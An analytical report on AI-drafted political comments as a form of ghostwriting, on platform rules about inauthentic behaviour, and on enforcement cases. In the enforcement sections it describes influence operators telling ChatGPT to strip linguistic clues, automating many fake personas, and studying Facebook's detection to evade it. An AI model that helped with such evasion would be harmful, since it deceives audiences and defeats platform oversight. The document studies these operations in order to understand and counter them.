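The tenant in case A, who edits a chatbot's draft of a comment on a housing rule and posts it, meets the ghostwriting conditions well. The tenant decided to comment, supplied the position, read the text and can answer questions about it, which is more than Harding and the chief executive did with their speeches.

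Responsibility may even be simpler to assign with a chatbot than with a human writer. Anderson notes that Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed a ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir about meeting the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and that the physician David Agus blamed his ghostwriter for plagiarism in his books. A professional ghostwriter typically guarantees in the contract that the work is original, but a tenant using a chatbot has no such guarantee and nobody else to blame.

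Bormann's objection is also weaker against the tenant than against a politician. Candidates ask voters to trust their abilities, while the tenant asks an agency to consider an objection to a rule. The agency needs to know whether the tenant's account of living in the building is true, not whether the tenant is witty or well read. Perlman's standard of plausibility would be dangerous here, because a chatbot can easily supply a plausible detail that nobody gave it. If the draft mentions a child with asthma and the tenant has no children, the comment is false evidence, and the tenant's approval makes that worse.

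The analogy is weaker on what the audience knows. Riley and Brown's students expected prominent people to have speechwriters, but few readers of letters to an agency would have expected a tenant to have one. This expectation is probably changing now that a sizeable share of ordinary writing involves AI. Until it has changed, some readers will misjudge how the letter was written, even if the tenant doesn't mean to mislead them.

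### The lost signal of effort

When writing a letter took time, officials could infer from receiving one that its sender cared about the issue. Suppose that 10,000 people mildly dislike a proposed rule and 500 strongly oppose it. If a good letter takes two hours to write, perhaps only the 500 will write. If a chatbot cuts the time to two minutes and everybody writes, officials receive 10,500 letters of similar quality, and fewer than one in twenty comes from a strong opponent. All the signatures are genuine, but officials can no longer tell from a single letter how much its sender cares.

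One reply is that effort was always a biased signal. A retired lawyer might write an impressive letter in half an hour, while a shift worker who struggles with English might need a weekend or give up. Counting polished letters therefore measured education and free time along with strength of feeling. People with money could also buy the appearance of effort. Anderson reports that top ghostwriters earn fees in the middle six figures, and describes generative AI as a promised "ghostwriter for the masses". Accepting a letter written by a landlord's lawyer while objecting to one a tenant wrote with a chatbot would restore the old signal by bringing back the inequality behind it.

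This reply doesn't restore the information officials have lost. Among people with similar education and free time, effort did help to separate strong opinions from weak ones. Officials can look for other signs of strong feeling, such as whether someone attends a hearing or responds to a follow-up question. They can also treat a polished letter from a stranger much like a signed form letter, as evidence that one person supports a position and endorses certain reasons for it. This does the tenant little harm, but it is less fair to someone who really did spend a weekend on a letter, because the official can't tell that letter from the others.

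None of these substitutes would work for the Vanderbilt email. It gave students no information they needed, so the thought behind it was most of its value.

### Volume and unread approval

Complaints that ghostwriters produce too many words are also older than AI. According to figures in Knapp and Hulbert's book, Abraham Lincoln gave an average of 16 speeches a year as president, Harry Truman 88 and Bill Clinton 550. In a 1964 *New York Times* article, excerpted in Pro Rhetoric's *From “Oratorical Inflation” … to Rhetorical Recession?*, the reporter Don Oberdorfer argued that Washington's speechwriters were probably not deceiving the public, because debates, press conferences and reporters would expose an incompetent politician. He worried more that a flood of ghostwritten speeches by people with nothing much to say would deaden public debate.

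That distinction is useful for AI. A thousand real people sending a thousand chatbot-drafted comments may overwhelm an office while deceiving it only about effort. An agency could respond with word limits or more staff and would have no reason to question anyone's sincerity. Oberdorfer's safeguard doesn't carry over, however. Reporters could question a senator who seemed not to understand a speech, but nobody can question a thousand commenters that way, so an office that receives letters in bulk has to take each signer's participation on trust.

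Trust is a problem because AI makes it easy to approve a message without reading it. This already violated the old norms, as Harding's embarrassment shows, and it is easy to fix, since reading a one-page comment takes a couple of minutes, far less than writing it. Reading also matters more with a chatbot. An executive who skips the final draft from a writer they have worked with for ten years can rely on that writer's knowledge of their opinions. A chatbot given a one-sentence request has much less information about the user's opinions and will fill the gaps with something generic.

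Standing permission is harder to judge, as in case E, where a person lets an AI agent post daily without checking. Organisations have long let staff write under a leader's name. In 2013 Barack Obama's Twitter account passed to Organizing for Action, a group that grew out of his election campaign and lobbied for legislation. According to the account's description, staff ran it and the president's own tweets were signed "-bo". Knapp and Hulbert consider this a reasonable compromise, although they note that critics disputed how transparent it was. Many followers probably never read the description, but the convention let readers tell which posts Obama claimed as his own and which came from staff. Someone using an AI agent could adopt a similar convention.

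### One ghostwriter for both sides

Human ghostwriters often write things they don't believe. Most of the political speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's study regarded this as part of the job. A Dutch prime minister's speechwriter had done it "a million times". Several American business speechwriters were less willing, and named tobacco companies and anti-abortion groups among the clients they would refuse. Robert Oliver, who wrote for South Korean officials, compared ghostwriters to lawyers, who give a good defence to clients they think are guilty.

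On this view, there is nothing wrong with one chatbot drafting both the tenant's comment in favour of a rent cap and the landlord's comment against it. The speechwriters' code would require a human writer working for both to tell them about the potential conflict of interest. That writer might favour one client or reveal one client's plans to the other. A chatbot that handles the two requests separately need not do either.

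The analogy gives less guidance about the combined effect of millions of drafts. A speechwriter's favourite arguments influence a handful of clients, while a popular language model may suggest the same argument to a large share of the people who ask it for help with a subject. Suppose a thousand tenants support the rent cap for their own reasons, such as staying near a school or a parent, but don't mention those reasons when they ask for a draft. If the model tends to write about economic stability, the agency could receive a thousand differently worded letters about economic stability. Even if every tenant read the draft and agreed with it before sending it, and so broke no rule about endorsement, the agency would get a false idea of why tenants want the cap.

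A form letter has the same effect on the signers' stated reasons, but readers can tell from the identical text that the reasons came from one source. The tenants can largely avoid the problem by telling the chatbot their actual reasons. Officials can help by asking commenters how a rule would affect them, which is harder to answer with a generic draft. Neither step requires identifying which letters a chatbot wrote.

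## What do the platforms' authenticity rules forbid?

Social media companies' authenticity rules mainly concern who controls an account and how its posts reach the site. Unlike ghostwriting norms, most of these rules don't depend on what a speaker did before speaking, such as reading the text and agreeing with it, which the companies can't observe. More recently, several platforms have begun to treat generic or mass-produced content as inauthentic, and a real person writing with a chatbot is more likely to break those rules.

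### Meta's standard

Meta's current standard on inauthentic behavior covers networks of "inauthentic assets" (accounts, Pages, groups and so on) controlled by the same person or people. It forbids using them to deceive Meta or its users about the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever the assets represent, to evade Meta's other rules, or to abuse its reporting system to harass or silence people. The ban includes "claimed use", so a firm can break it just by claiming to run a fake network.

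The tenant in case A wouldn't break this standard by posting the housing comment on Facebook, because the tenant would be using their own account and a single account isn't a network. The personas in case D clearly would break it, since one firm controls all 200 and each misrepresents who is speaking. The person in case E, whose AI agent posts every day, wouldn't break it, because the account still represents the person it appears to represent.

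Meta classes the most sophisticated networks as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), and calls it "foreign interference" if the operators are in a different country from their audience. On a literal reading, a foreign government could avoid the "foreign interference" label by hiring a firm in the audience's country to run the fake accounts, though Meta could still remove them as CIB.

The penalty depends on whether Meta classifies a network as CIB. In the policy update Gleicher announced in October 2019, Facebook said it would remove every account directly involved in domestic CIB, including real ones, and permanently ban any organisation that existed mainly to run such campaigns. For other inauthentic behaviour, it might only issue a warning, temporarily restrict an account or reduce the reach of its posts. People who take part under their own names therefore risk losing their accounts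 if Meta decides that the network is CIB. Under the current standard, if operators take over part of a genuine group, Meta may remove the operators and leave the group alone.

### What Meta took out

Meta has rewritten the standard several times. Around October 2019 it moved the standard from a broader section on misrepresentation into its own section. Later versions were much more detailed, but Meta then cut most of the detail.

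| | Around October 2019 | Version before the current one | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover real accounts that mislead? | Yes, any account or Page | No, only "inauthentic assets" | No, only "inauthentic assets" |
| Deception about identity or origin | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Deception about purpose | Barred | Barred | Not mentioned |
| Deception about popularity | Barred | Barred | Not mentioned |
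| Deception about who owns or controls a Page | Not mentioned, but added soon afterwards | Barred | Not mentioned |
| Must CIB aim mainly to manipulate public debate? | No | Yes | No |

The change in the first row matters for hidden sponsors. If the Bell employees had posted their app reviews on Facebook, the 2019 wording would arguably have covered them, because it barred anyone from using an account to mislead people about the account's purpose. The current wording wouldn't, because a real employee's account isn't an inauthentic asset. It more easily covers a campaign such as Friends of Glass, which presented a manufacturers' project as a citizens' movement, because the campaign's Page would misrepresent who owned it.

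The earlier versions also explicitly barred fake networks from misleading people about how popular something was. The version before the current one described several ways of doing this, such as using a network to deliver large quantities of fake engagement. Meta now has to treat such cases as deception about the "origin of an audience". That wording may cover a politician whose 5,000 admirers are all fake accounts run from one office, but it is less direct than the earlier rule.

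Meta may have divided its rules on inauthenticity, including fake popularity, among several documents. It has separate standards for spam, account integrity and "authentic identity representation", and the spam standard would be a natural place for a ban on fake likes. Its advertising standard still bars advertisers from using inauthentic assets to deceive people about the "origin, popularity, or purpose" of their content. Under its ranking rules, Meta also reduces the distribution of content that seemingly unrelated Pages or accounts share in a coordinated, artificial way. Someone who reads only the standard on inauthentic behavior will still get a narrower idea of inauthenticity than the company had in 2019.

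One version of Meta's CIB definition required that an operation mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta later removed that requirement. While it was in force, a firm using 200 fake personas to praise a mattress wasn't running CIB, however carefully it hid, but under the current text it could be. Meta also replaced "inauthentic accounts" with "false identities", which fits cases like "Conservative Alabama Politics" better because only the Page had a false identity.

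### Real accounts acting together

In September 2021 Facebook extended its approach to coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) to similar campaigns that didn't involve impersonation, in which networks of real accounts worked together to break the site's rules. Robertson reported the change in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*. (A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to post under false identities.)

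Penalising such a network requires a justification other than inauthenticity, because its members are who they appear to be. Coordination alone isn't enough, since a platform that punished it would have to act against most political organising. Suppose 300 members of a tenants' union agree to post in favour of a rent cap on the same afternoon. The members are real and mean what they say, so a reader who counts the posts gets the right number of supporters. The reader's only likely mistake is to think that 300 people had the idea separately. A landlords' association could organise 300 landlords in the same way.

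Facebook required that members of the network also break other rules. When they do, the company can penalize the accounts as a network, which is harsher than dealing with one post at a time. But a damaging campaign can avoid the policy if every individual post is acceptable. Removing the condition would let the company act against such a campaign, but would also put the tenants' union at risk. As Douek argued, coordination is a matter of degree, and no obvious number of posts or planning meetings separates a legitimate campaign from an abusive one.

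The rules differ on X, formerly Twitter, where *Authenticity* (2025) explicitly permits "authentically coordinating with others" to support or oppose a cause, but bars people from coordinating to exchange likes, replies, reposts or follows. The union's 300 members could therefore all post in favour of the rent cap but couldn't agree to like each other's posts. This distinction is workable because a post shows that somebody holds an opinion, while a traded like suggests approval that may not exist.

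TikTok's guidelines from September 2025 were broader. They barred "accounts coordinating secretly to promote a candidate or political issue", according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), and the clause could apply even if nobody used a fake account. Read literally, it would have covered the union if the members had made their plans in a private chat. TikTok probably didn't intend the clause to reach that far, since it defined covert influence operations as networks that work together to mislead people or its systems, but the members couldn't have known this from the clause alone.

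AI assistance makes one kind of coordination rule easier to satisfy. X bars people from repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical text, known as "copypasta". A campaign that gives its supporters a paragraph to paste several times a week risks breaking this rule. If the supporters ask a chatbot to reword the paragraph each time, they probably won't break it, even though the campaign has the same organisers, supporters and message.

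### Fake identities, bots and AI text

On X, TikTok, Reddit and LinkedIn, the rules about fake identities and automation are fairly similar, but the platforms treat AI-written text differently.

| Platform | Fake identities | Automation | Text that a person wrote with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Bars invented identities that deceive or disrupt, but allows pseudonyms | Allows labelled bots; AI reply bots need written approval | No specific rule |
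| TikTok, under its 2025 guidelines | Barred fake people and organisations meant to mislead | Barred bots that write fake comments, and automation that runs many accounts | No required label |
| Reddit | Asks suspicious accounts to verify that a human is behind them | Allows bots that carry an "[App]" label | Allowed, but moderators can set their own rules |
| LinkedIn | Offers filters for verification | Acts against tools that post comments in bulk | Allowed, but generic posts reach fewer people |

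X uses the word "authenticity" most broadly. Its policy covers inauthentic accounts, behaviors and content, including fake personas, excessive hashtags and phishing links. In a filing with California's attorney general, X said it had combined its rules on spam, impersonation and scams without changing their language. Much of the policy is therefore an ordinary spam policy with a new title, which makes it a poor guide to what authenticity means.

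X's rules allow ghostwriting. A user doesn't have to display a real identity, can run up to ten accounts for different purposes, and can hand an account over to a social media manager. The policy doesn't require the account holder to choose the words, and its section on synthetic media covers material such as altered video and audio. Case A wouldn't break any of these rules.

Case E is harder, because X has detailed rules for software that posts on someone's behalf. Under X's *Automation rules*, last updated in April 2026, connecting an app to an account isn't enough to authorise automatic posting. The developer must also describe the types of action the app will take, get the user's express consent to them and let the user opt out at any time. Because this consent doesn't have to cover each post, and X holds account holders responsible for whatever the app does, a person can be responsible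 for a post they have never read.

X's guidance for developers also gives readers some protection. It requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, identify the bot's operator in the profile and link to an account that a human manages, and it forbids bots from impersonating humans. If the agent in case E posts every day under its owner's name and photograph without a label, it appears to break these rules, even if the owner would have agreed with every post. An agent that operates the website through scripts instead of using X's official interface breaks another rule, and the owner could lose the account permanently.

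X is strictest about replies, which reach people who haven't asked to hear from the sender. Anyone who wants to run an AI reply bot needs X's written approval. Since February 2026, X has also blocked automated replies sent through its developer interface unless the original author has mentioned or quoted the replying account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The block doesn't apply to someone who has a chatbot write a reply and then posts it by hand.

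TikTok's 2025 guidelines required users to label AI-generated content that showed realistic-looking scenes or people. TikTok defined AI-generated content as images, video or audio made or changed by AI, which left out text. A tenant could read a chatbot's script to the camera, or have a generic computer voice read it, without adding a label, but would have needed one if they used AI to imitate a real person's voice. The rule depended on what viewers thought they were seeing and hearing, regardless of who wrote the script.

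TikTok's rules on sponsors were stricter than Meta's. They barred users from posting on behalf of a foreign government or other foreign entity without saying so, and from accepting payment for political content even if they disclosed it. A real influencer secretly working for a foreign government would therefore have broken TikTok's rules, but might not count as an inauthentic asset under Meta's. TikTok's 2025 guidelines also barred people from hiding an account's "real identity or intent" to influence politics. The March 2023 version, in TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity*, had instead listed five things a covert campaign might mislead people about: identity, origin, operating location, popularity and purpose. TikTok announced another version for 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a record of policy changes.

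Reddit's rules focus on whether a human is present. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, set them out in March 2026 under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). He wanted users to "know when you're talking to a person and when you're not" (quoted in Social Media Today). Accounts with signs of automated posting may have to pass a check such as Face ID, and Reddit may restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

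Using AI to write a post or comment doesn't break Reddit's sitewide policy, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. The tenant could still attract attention by accident. Among other signs, Reddit looks at how fast an account tries to write or post, and somebody who pastes in 400 words from a chatbot appears to have written them instantly. The tenant could presumably pass the human verification check, since a human is behind the account.

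### Rules about the content itself

A rule about the speaker, unlike a rule about the text, can allow a post on one account and forbid the same post on another. Under Meta's standard, a real landlord may post "I oppose the rent cap," but a firm may not post it through a network of invented tenants. A rule against generic or AI-written text would treat both cases the same way. Automation rules fall in between, because they concern how a post reached the site.

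LinkedIn's campaign against "AI slop" (superficial content mass-produced with AI) is mostly about text. Laura Lorenzetti, a LinkedIn vice president, accepts that members use AI to write, but says that posts and comments "need to represent your voice and your perspectives" (quoted in Social Media Today). The Decoder reported that LinkedIn's detection systems look for posts that appear AI-generated and lack a clear perspective. LinkedIn also acts against comments that tools post in bulk, though this is more about behaviour than text.

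Someone with a definite opinion may ask a chatbot to express it and get back a paragraph that states the opinion correctly but in a bland voice. This person meets the ghostwriting conditions, but LinkedIn might still class the post as slop. LinkedIn can't see whether the author has a perspective, so it judges how the perspective comes across on the page. This is hard on people who use a chatbot because they find it difficult to write distinctively, such as some second-language writers.

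The usual penalty is mild. LinkedIn makes flagged posts less likely to spread beyond the author's immediate network, according to AlternativeTo's *LinkedIn implements new detection measures to combat AI content and fake profiles*. LinkedIn's early tests correctly identified generic content 94% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often they flagged good posts by mistake. The tenant in Case A wouldn't break a LinkedIn rule but might get fewer readers.

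Members can now flag posts too. In July 2026 LinkedIn introduced a "Seems like AI slop" button, and its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said the tool would also tell authors when a post sounded "inauthentic", Fortune reported. Readers who click the button are judging style, since they cannot know whether the author believes the post. An author posting sincerely from a verified account can still get the warning.

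LinkedIn had encouraged much of this writing by offering its own AI tools for drafting posts. It then announced that it was scrapping its AI publishing features, as TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026) reported. Members who had followed the site's prompts a few months earlier could reasonably wonder what they had done wrong. The company would presumably reply that it objects to low-value posts and never objected to AI assistance. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes its aim similarly, as reducing AI content without original thought while letting better posts succeed even if the writers used AI.

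YouTube applies the word "inauthentic" to a channel's output. In July 2025 it announced that repetitive, mass-produced content counted as inauthentic and couldn't earn money, and in January 2026 it removed 16 major channels from the programme that pays creators, according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*. A channel can break this rule even if its owner uses their real name and has no hidden sponsor, and a covert political operation could comply with it by making varied, original videos. The tenant in case A would comply, because one comment about a housing rule isn't mass production.

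Platforms also penalise copied material, a problem older than chatbots. TikTok's 2025 guidelines kept videos out of its main recommendation feed if they reused other people's material without adding anything new. Chatbot text usually isn't copied from someone else's post, so a rule against reuse wouldn't normally apply to it. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*, reported that TikTok planned to test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine. Because the test would look at accounts, a single AI-assisted post about a rent cap wouldn't be enough to make someone a spammer.

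The tenant does break a rule when posting in a community that bans AI-written text outright. Reddit leaves this choice to the volunteers who moderate each community, so the same comment can be allowed in one and forbidden in another. A ban can make sense in a writing group or an advice forum, which people may join to read what other members came up with themselves. A community that discusses local housing has less reason for a ban, because its members, like the agency, mostly need accurate information.

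Moderators who adopt a ban also have to decide how much AI help to allow. A tenant might use a chatbot to correct spelling, translate a comment from Spanish, or draft a whole comment, half of which the tenant then changes. Any of these might count as AI-written, depending on how the moderators word the rule. A ban would also miss the firm in case D if its employees wrote the personas' posts by hand. To remove those accounts, Reddit would have to show that the personas weren't real people.

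## What has enforcement of these rules caught, and by what signals?

Platforms can seldom prove directly that a persona isn't a real person, so investigators look at how groups of accounts behave and what connects them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mostly covers the first half of the year, describes networks the company removed for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Meta identified generative AI in all of them. Some operators had used it only to make profile photos, while others had used it to automate much of their output. Meta still found the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

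A behavioural signal is a pattern of activity that suggests deception regardless of what is posted, such as a set of accounts that exist only to comment on another set. Technical indicators include internet addresses, devices and phone numbers. Network analysis traces links between accounts, such as shared control of a Page. Meta gave counts for twelve networks, which together had 470 Facebook accounts and 1,243 Instagram accounts. Nearly three-quarters of these accounts belonged to one operation based in Israel.

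### Comments for hire

The Israeli operation had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Meta judged that it was influence for hire, probably run for several clients. The operators first set up Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic groups and activists. They then linked clusters of automated fake accounts to an AI company's model, which mass-produced comments to fit each post. The fake accounts left these comments under the main accounts' posts to make the posts look popular and reach more people. The operators called this tactic "Mother-Child". They spent about $100 on advertising.

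The network used the same method to spread very different messages. Before France's 2026 municipal elections, it created brands to criticise candidates and warn of the "Islamization" of France. It also posted partisan content in Togo and Gabon, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and aimed a few of its bots at the New York mayoral campaign.

This is close to case D, the firm with 200 invented personas. AI made each comment easier to produce and relevant to the post above it, so a search for copied text would have found little. The operators couldn't easily keep the same clusters of accounts from repeatedly appearing under the same few brands. Meta didn't publish the exact clue that exposed them, and wrote only that it found the network while investigating suspected CIB in the region.

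About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, but that figure doesn't show how many of the followers were genuine or how many people believed what they read. Removing the accounts ended the false identities on Meta's platforms, but Meta didn't name the clients, so French readers still don't know who paid for the posts.

### A think tank found through ChatGPT

Even small operations can be elaborate. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank supposedly based in Israel. The Pages had about 200 followers, as did the Instagram accounts. The operators, whom Meta linked to Russia, invented a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that claimed to measure countries' independence. They also used AI to create fictitious analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, whose faces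 appeared both in profile photos and in videos where they spoke to the camera.

Meta found the network after reviewing information from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for English comments and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They posted the results on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. People reading the fluent English comments on LinkedIn could not see the Russian prompts that OpenAI saw.

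Most of the institute's website had nothing to do with ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a Migration Policy Institute article on migration governance, co-written by Kate Hooper. The Burke site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used her photograph. Other articles seemed to be machine translations. One called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

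An AI-text detector would presumably have passed the copied articles as human-written, because real scholars had written them. The Burke site's claim about who was behind the text was false, whereas the tenant in case A honestly signed a comment worded by a chatbot.

Meta has also passed information to OpenAI. Its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) describes a Russian network that posed as grassroots news sources in sub-Saharan Africa. After Meta shared what it knew, OpenAI found the same operators using its models and removed them.

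OpenAI can only see people who use its products, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort ran AI models on its own equipment. OpenAI would not see an operator who did all the drafting on such models. Monitoring also reduces ordinary users' privacy, since a company that can read a propagandist's prompts can read theirs too.

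### Which patterns gave networks away

Meta's case studies describe how the networks operated in more detail than how investigators first noticed them. The table below covers seven of these case studies, including one from Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). The last column lists a pattern Meta described in each case, which was not necessarily the first clue.

| Network | Published | How the case began | Pattern that Meta described |
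|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers in Africa, probably working for Russians | December 2025 | Meta's own investigation, helped by French government reporting | Nearly identical ads, often within two days, with the same odd spellings |
| Iranian personas aimed at the US | March 2026 | Meta's own investigation and automated systems | Infrastructure and behaviour in common across accounts |
| Pakistani military's media wing | March 2026 | Information from another company | Fake accounts running the Pages |
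| Israeli operation for hire | August 2026 | Meta's own investigation | Automated accounts boosting the main ones |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Information from OpenAI | Invented experts promoting an invented institute |
| Russian network aimed at Hungary | August 2026 | Meta's own investigation | Dormant Pages renamed at the same time |
| Network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria | August 2026 | Not stated | Identical posts from different accounts in quick succession |

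Some of these patterns are in the text. The freelancers in Africa wrote "4ng0la" and "fr@nce" to get past Meta's filters, and the shared spellings helped show that one source was giving them instructions. The Ukrainian and Bulgarian network had a language model write a unique article for each of its fake news sites, but posted identical messages from different accounts. A chatbot could easily have reworded those messages, so operators can remove this kind of clue with less work than before.

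Other clues are harder to remove. In its December 2025 report, Meta traced websites aimed at the 2024 US election to an Iranian web designer who had run a central part of an operation Meta had disrupted nearly ten years earlier. Better prose wouldn't have hidden that connection. Meta argues that such signals are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI", though it expects defenders' current advantage to be temporary. It hadn't yet seen hostile operators use AI agents extensively.

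Operators are trying to hide the behavioural clues that platforms use to detect them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably working for a private Chinese technology company, that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. In internal reports, the group discussed Facebook's detection methods and recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the activity of different accounts. An AI agent running each persona on its own schedule could follow that advice much more consistently than a human employee.

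Genuine users produce all these signals too. People use virtual private networks for privacy, families share a computer, and somebody who hasn't posted for two years may come back because of a rent increase. The 300 members of a tenants' union who post on the same afternoon are coordinating, so their posts will look coordinated. An association whose software posted for thousands of real supporters, as in case B, might leave much the same traces of central control as a fake network. To identify a fake network, investigators have to show that the people are invented or that somebody has hidden who controls the accounts, and no single signal is enough to show either.

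The tenant in case A is fairly safe from this kind of investigation, because posting one chatbot-drafted comment from an ordinary account leaves no pattern of control. The person in case E is more exposed, because an AI agent that posts every morning through a script is a bot in the relevant sense and may look like one to the platform.

### Real people working for hidden sponsors

Some operators now have less need for fake accounts. In late 2025 Meta reported that Russian operations in Africa were increasingly hiring local social media managers, who used their own established accounts. The larger of two such networks had 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages and spent about $107,300 on ads. About 621,400 accounts followed the Pages, which claimed to be local news outlets, promoted Russian interests and attacked African partnerships with France and the United States.

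In most cases Meta had no evidence that the freelancers knew about the Russian backing. It removed them anyway, mainly because they had tried to evade its checks on political ads and had used fake accounts to return after earlier removals. It isn't clear what Meta would have done with a freelancer who did neither and took the job in good faith. Such a person would be a real user with a real account, but the principal, Goffman's term for the person whose position the posts state, would be hidden from them as well as from the audience.

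The method spread to a network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russian individuals, where Meta again found freelancers. Its 24 Pages had about 184,200 followers. The network first ran patriotic ads without political content to attract a genuine audience, then added political posts.

A second front organisation, the Social Research Center, took this further. Operators in Russia ran it as a supposed platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the centre recruited local researchers, apparently without telling them who was in charge. Much of what it published seemed to be their own original work. They wrote sincerely and without much help from AI, but their work lent credibility to a sponsor they hadn't heard of. The operators used ChatGPT elsewhere,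 for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

In the Iranian operation that Antoniuk also described, seven fake journalists pitched articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long drafts and prepare pitches, as many honest freelance writers now do. A ban on AI assistance would have turned away some of those honest writers, and a skilled operator could still have submitted an article written without AI. Editors would have had a better chance of catching the fake journalists if they had insisted on video calls and checked references.

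NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that campaigns to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Removing fake accounts does not remove the articles, and a genuine reader who shares one is honestly expressing an opinion.

Hidden sponsors can also be domestic. One of the networks that Meta described in December 2025 was in Moldova, and Meta linked it to people associated with the regional government of Gagauzia. Under the brand "Voice of Gagauzia", the operators filmed interviews with local residents that looked like an independent initiative but promoted campaign messages in support of the Heart of Moldova party. The residents were real and may have believed what they said, but the interviews gave a false impression of who had organised them,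 as did Friends of Glass, the industry-run "citizens' movement".

The Pakistani military's media wing ran accounts that posed as journalists, activists and other residents of Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist conflict. Meta removed 23 Facebook accounts, 8 Pages and 14 Instagram accounts. About 64,000 accounts followed the Pages. The operators used AI to identify targets, write in English and Urdu, generate video of fake journalists conducting interviews, and praise the government in comments. The military could have promoted its message of national unity openly, but the operation depended on Balochi readers taking an appeal from a neighbour differently from one by the army.

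In Poland, Meta traced a network of 55 Facebook accounts and 36 Pages to one person. The personas' politics ranged from left to right so that they could join different political groups, and the operators also used the network to boost their own authentic profiles. Meta identified no foreign government or paying client, so a search limited to foreign state operations would have missed the network.

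Covert operators can also exploit complaints that real people have. The Chinese group that studied Facebook's detection methods also posed as Americans from various backgrounds on X and complained that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. OpenAI noted that the group linked to legitimate news stories and exploited existing public concerns. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement. A real customer worried about bills could have used ChatGPT to write the same post, and neither the text nor the opinion would have been a reason to remove it. OpenAI also has an interest in this debate because it depends on data centres. Its evidence about the accounts may be sound, but it doesn't show that opposition to data centres is largely Chinese in origin, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it is.

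### The experiment on r/changemyview

Company reports list what investigators found, so they can't show how much the investigators missed. An experiment on Reddit gives some indication, because the people who ran the fake accounts later admitted it. Users of r/changemyview post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In April 2025 the forum's moderators disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months.

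In many of the comments, the accounts claimed invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the reply could be tailored to them. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and that no user had said they suspected AI was writing them. They decided not to publish after the disclosure caused an outcry.

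Reddit's chief legal officer said that the company had detected many of the accounts, which suggests that its automated systems did better than the forum's users. But the accounts were also harder to detect than a commercial operation's would be. There were few of them, they didn't boost one another's comments, and the researchers said that a person had reviewed each comment before posting it. There were therefore fewer behavioural signals of coordination than in the Israeli case.

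The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-written comments, so a user who had a chatbot tidy up a sincere argument would also have broken them. Moderators and users were most disturbed by the invented personal experiences. Someone who reads that a trauma counsellor disagrees with them weighs the counsellor's testimony as well as the argument, and may give up a belief because of it. A graduate student making up such testimony by hand could hardly have produced so much of it in so many voices.

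### What the record leaves out

 

By Meta's count, 53 of the networks it has removed came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, and the United States was the most frequent target. These numbers depend on where Meta's investigators look and what they can find. Meta said in December 2025 that its report covered only notable trends and investigations, not all of its enforcement. Anthropic (2026) likewise said that the cases in its threat report were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

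Selection bias weakens Meta's conclusion that behavioural detection still works against operators who use AI. Its reports cover only networks it caught, so a network whose use of AI defeated its methods wouldn't appear in them. Meta is also evaluating its own performance. Investigations of the Burke Institute and the Pakistani network began with information from other companies, and the Pakistani network had tens of thousands of followers by the time Meta removed it. Meta may have been about to find both on its own, but nothing in its account shows that.

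X had apparently suspended a set of fake accounts independently, before OpenAI published its findings on the Chinese operations. OpenAI and Meta also reached similar conclusions about the Burke Institute from different data. Outsiders can check part of the record because Meta publishes technical indicators and, through its Influence Operations Research Archive, gives vetted researchers access to what removed networks had posted publicly. The archive lets researchers study those posts, but it is less useful for confirming who controlled the accounts.

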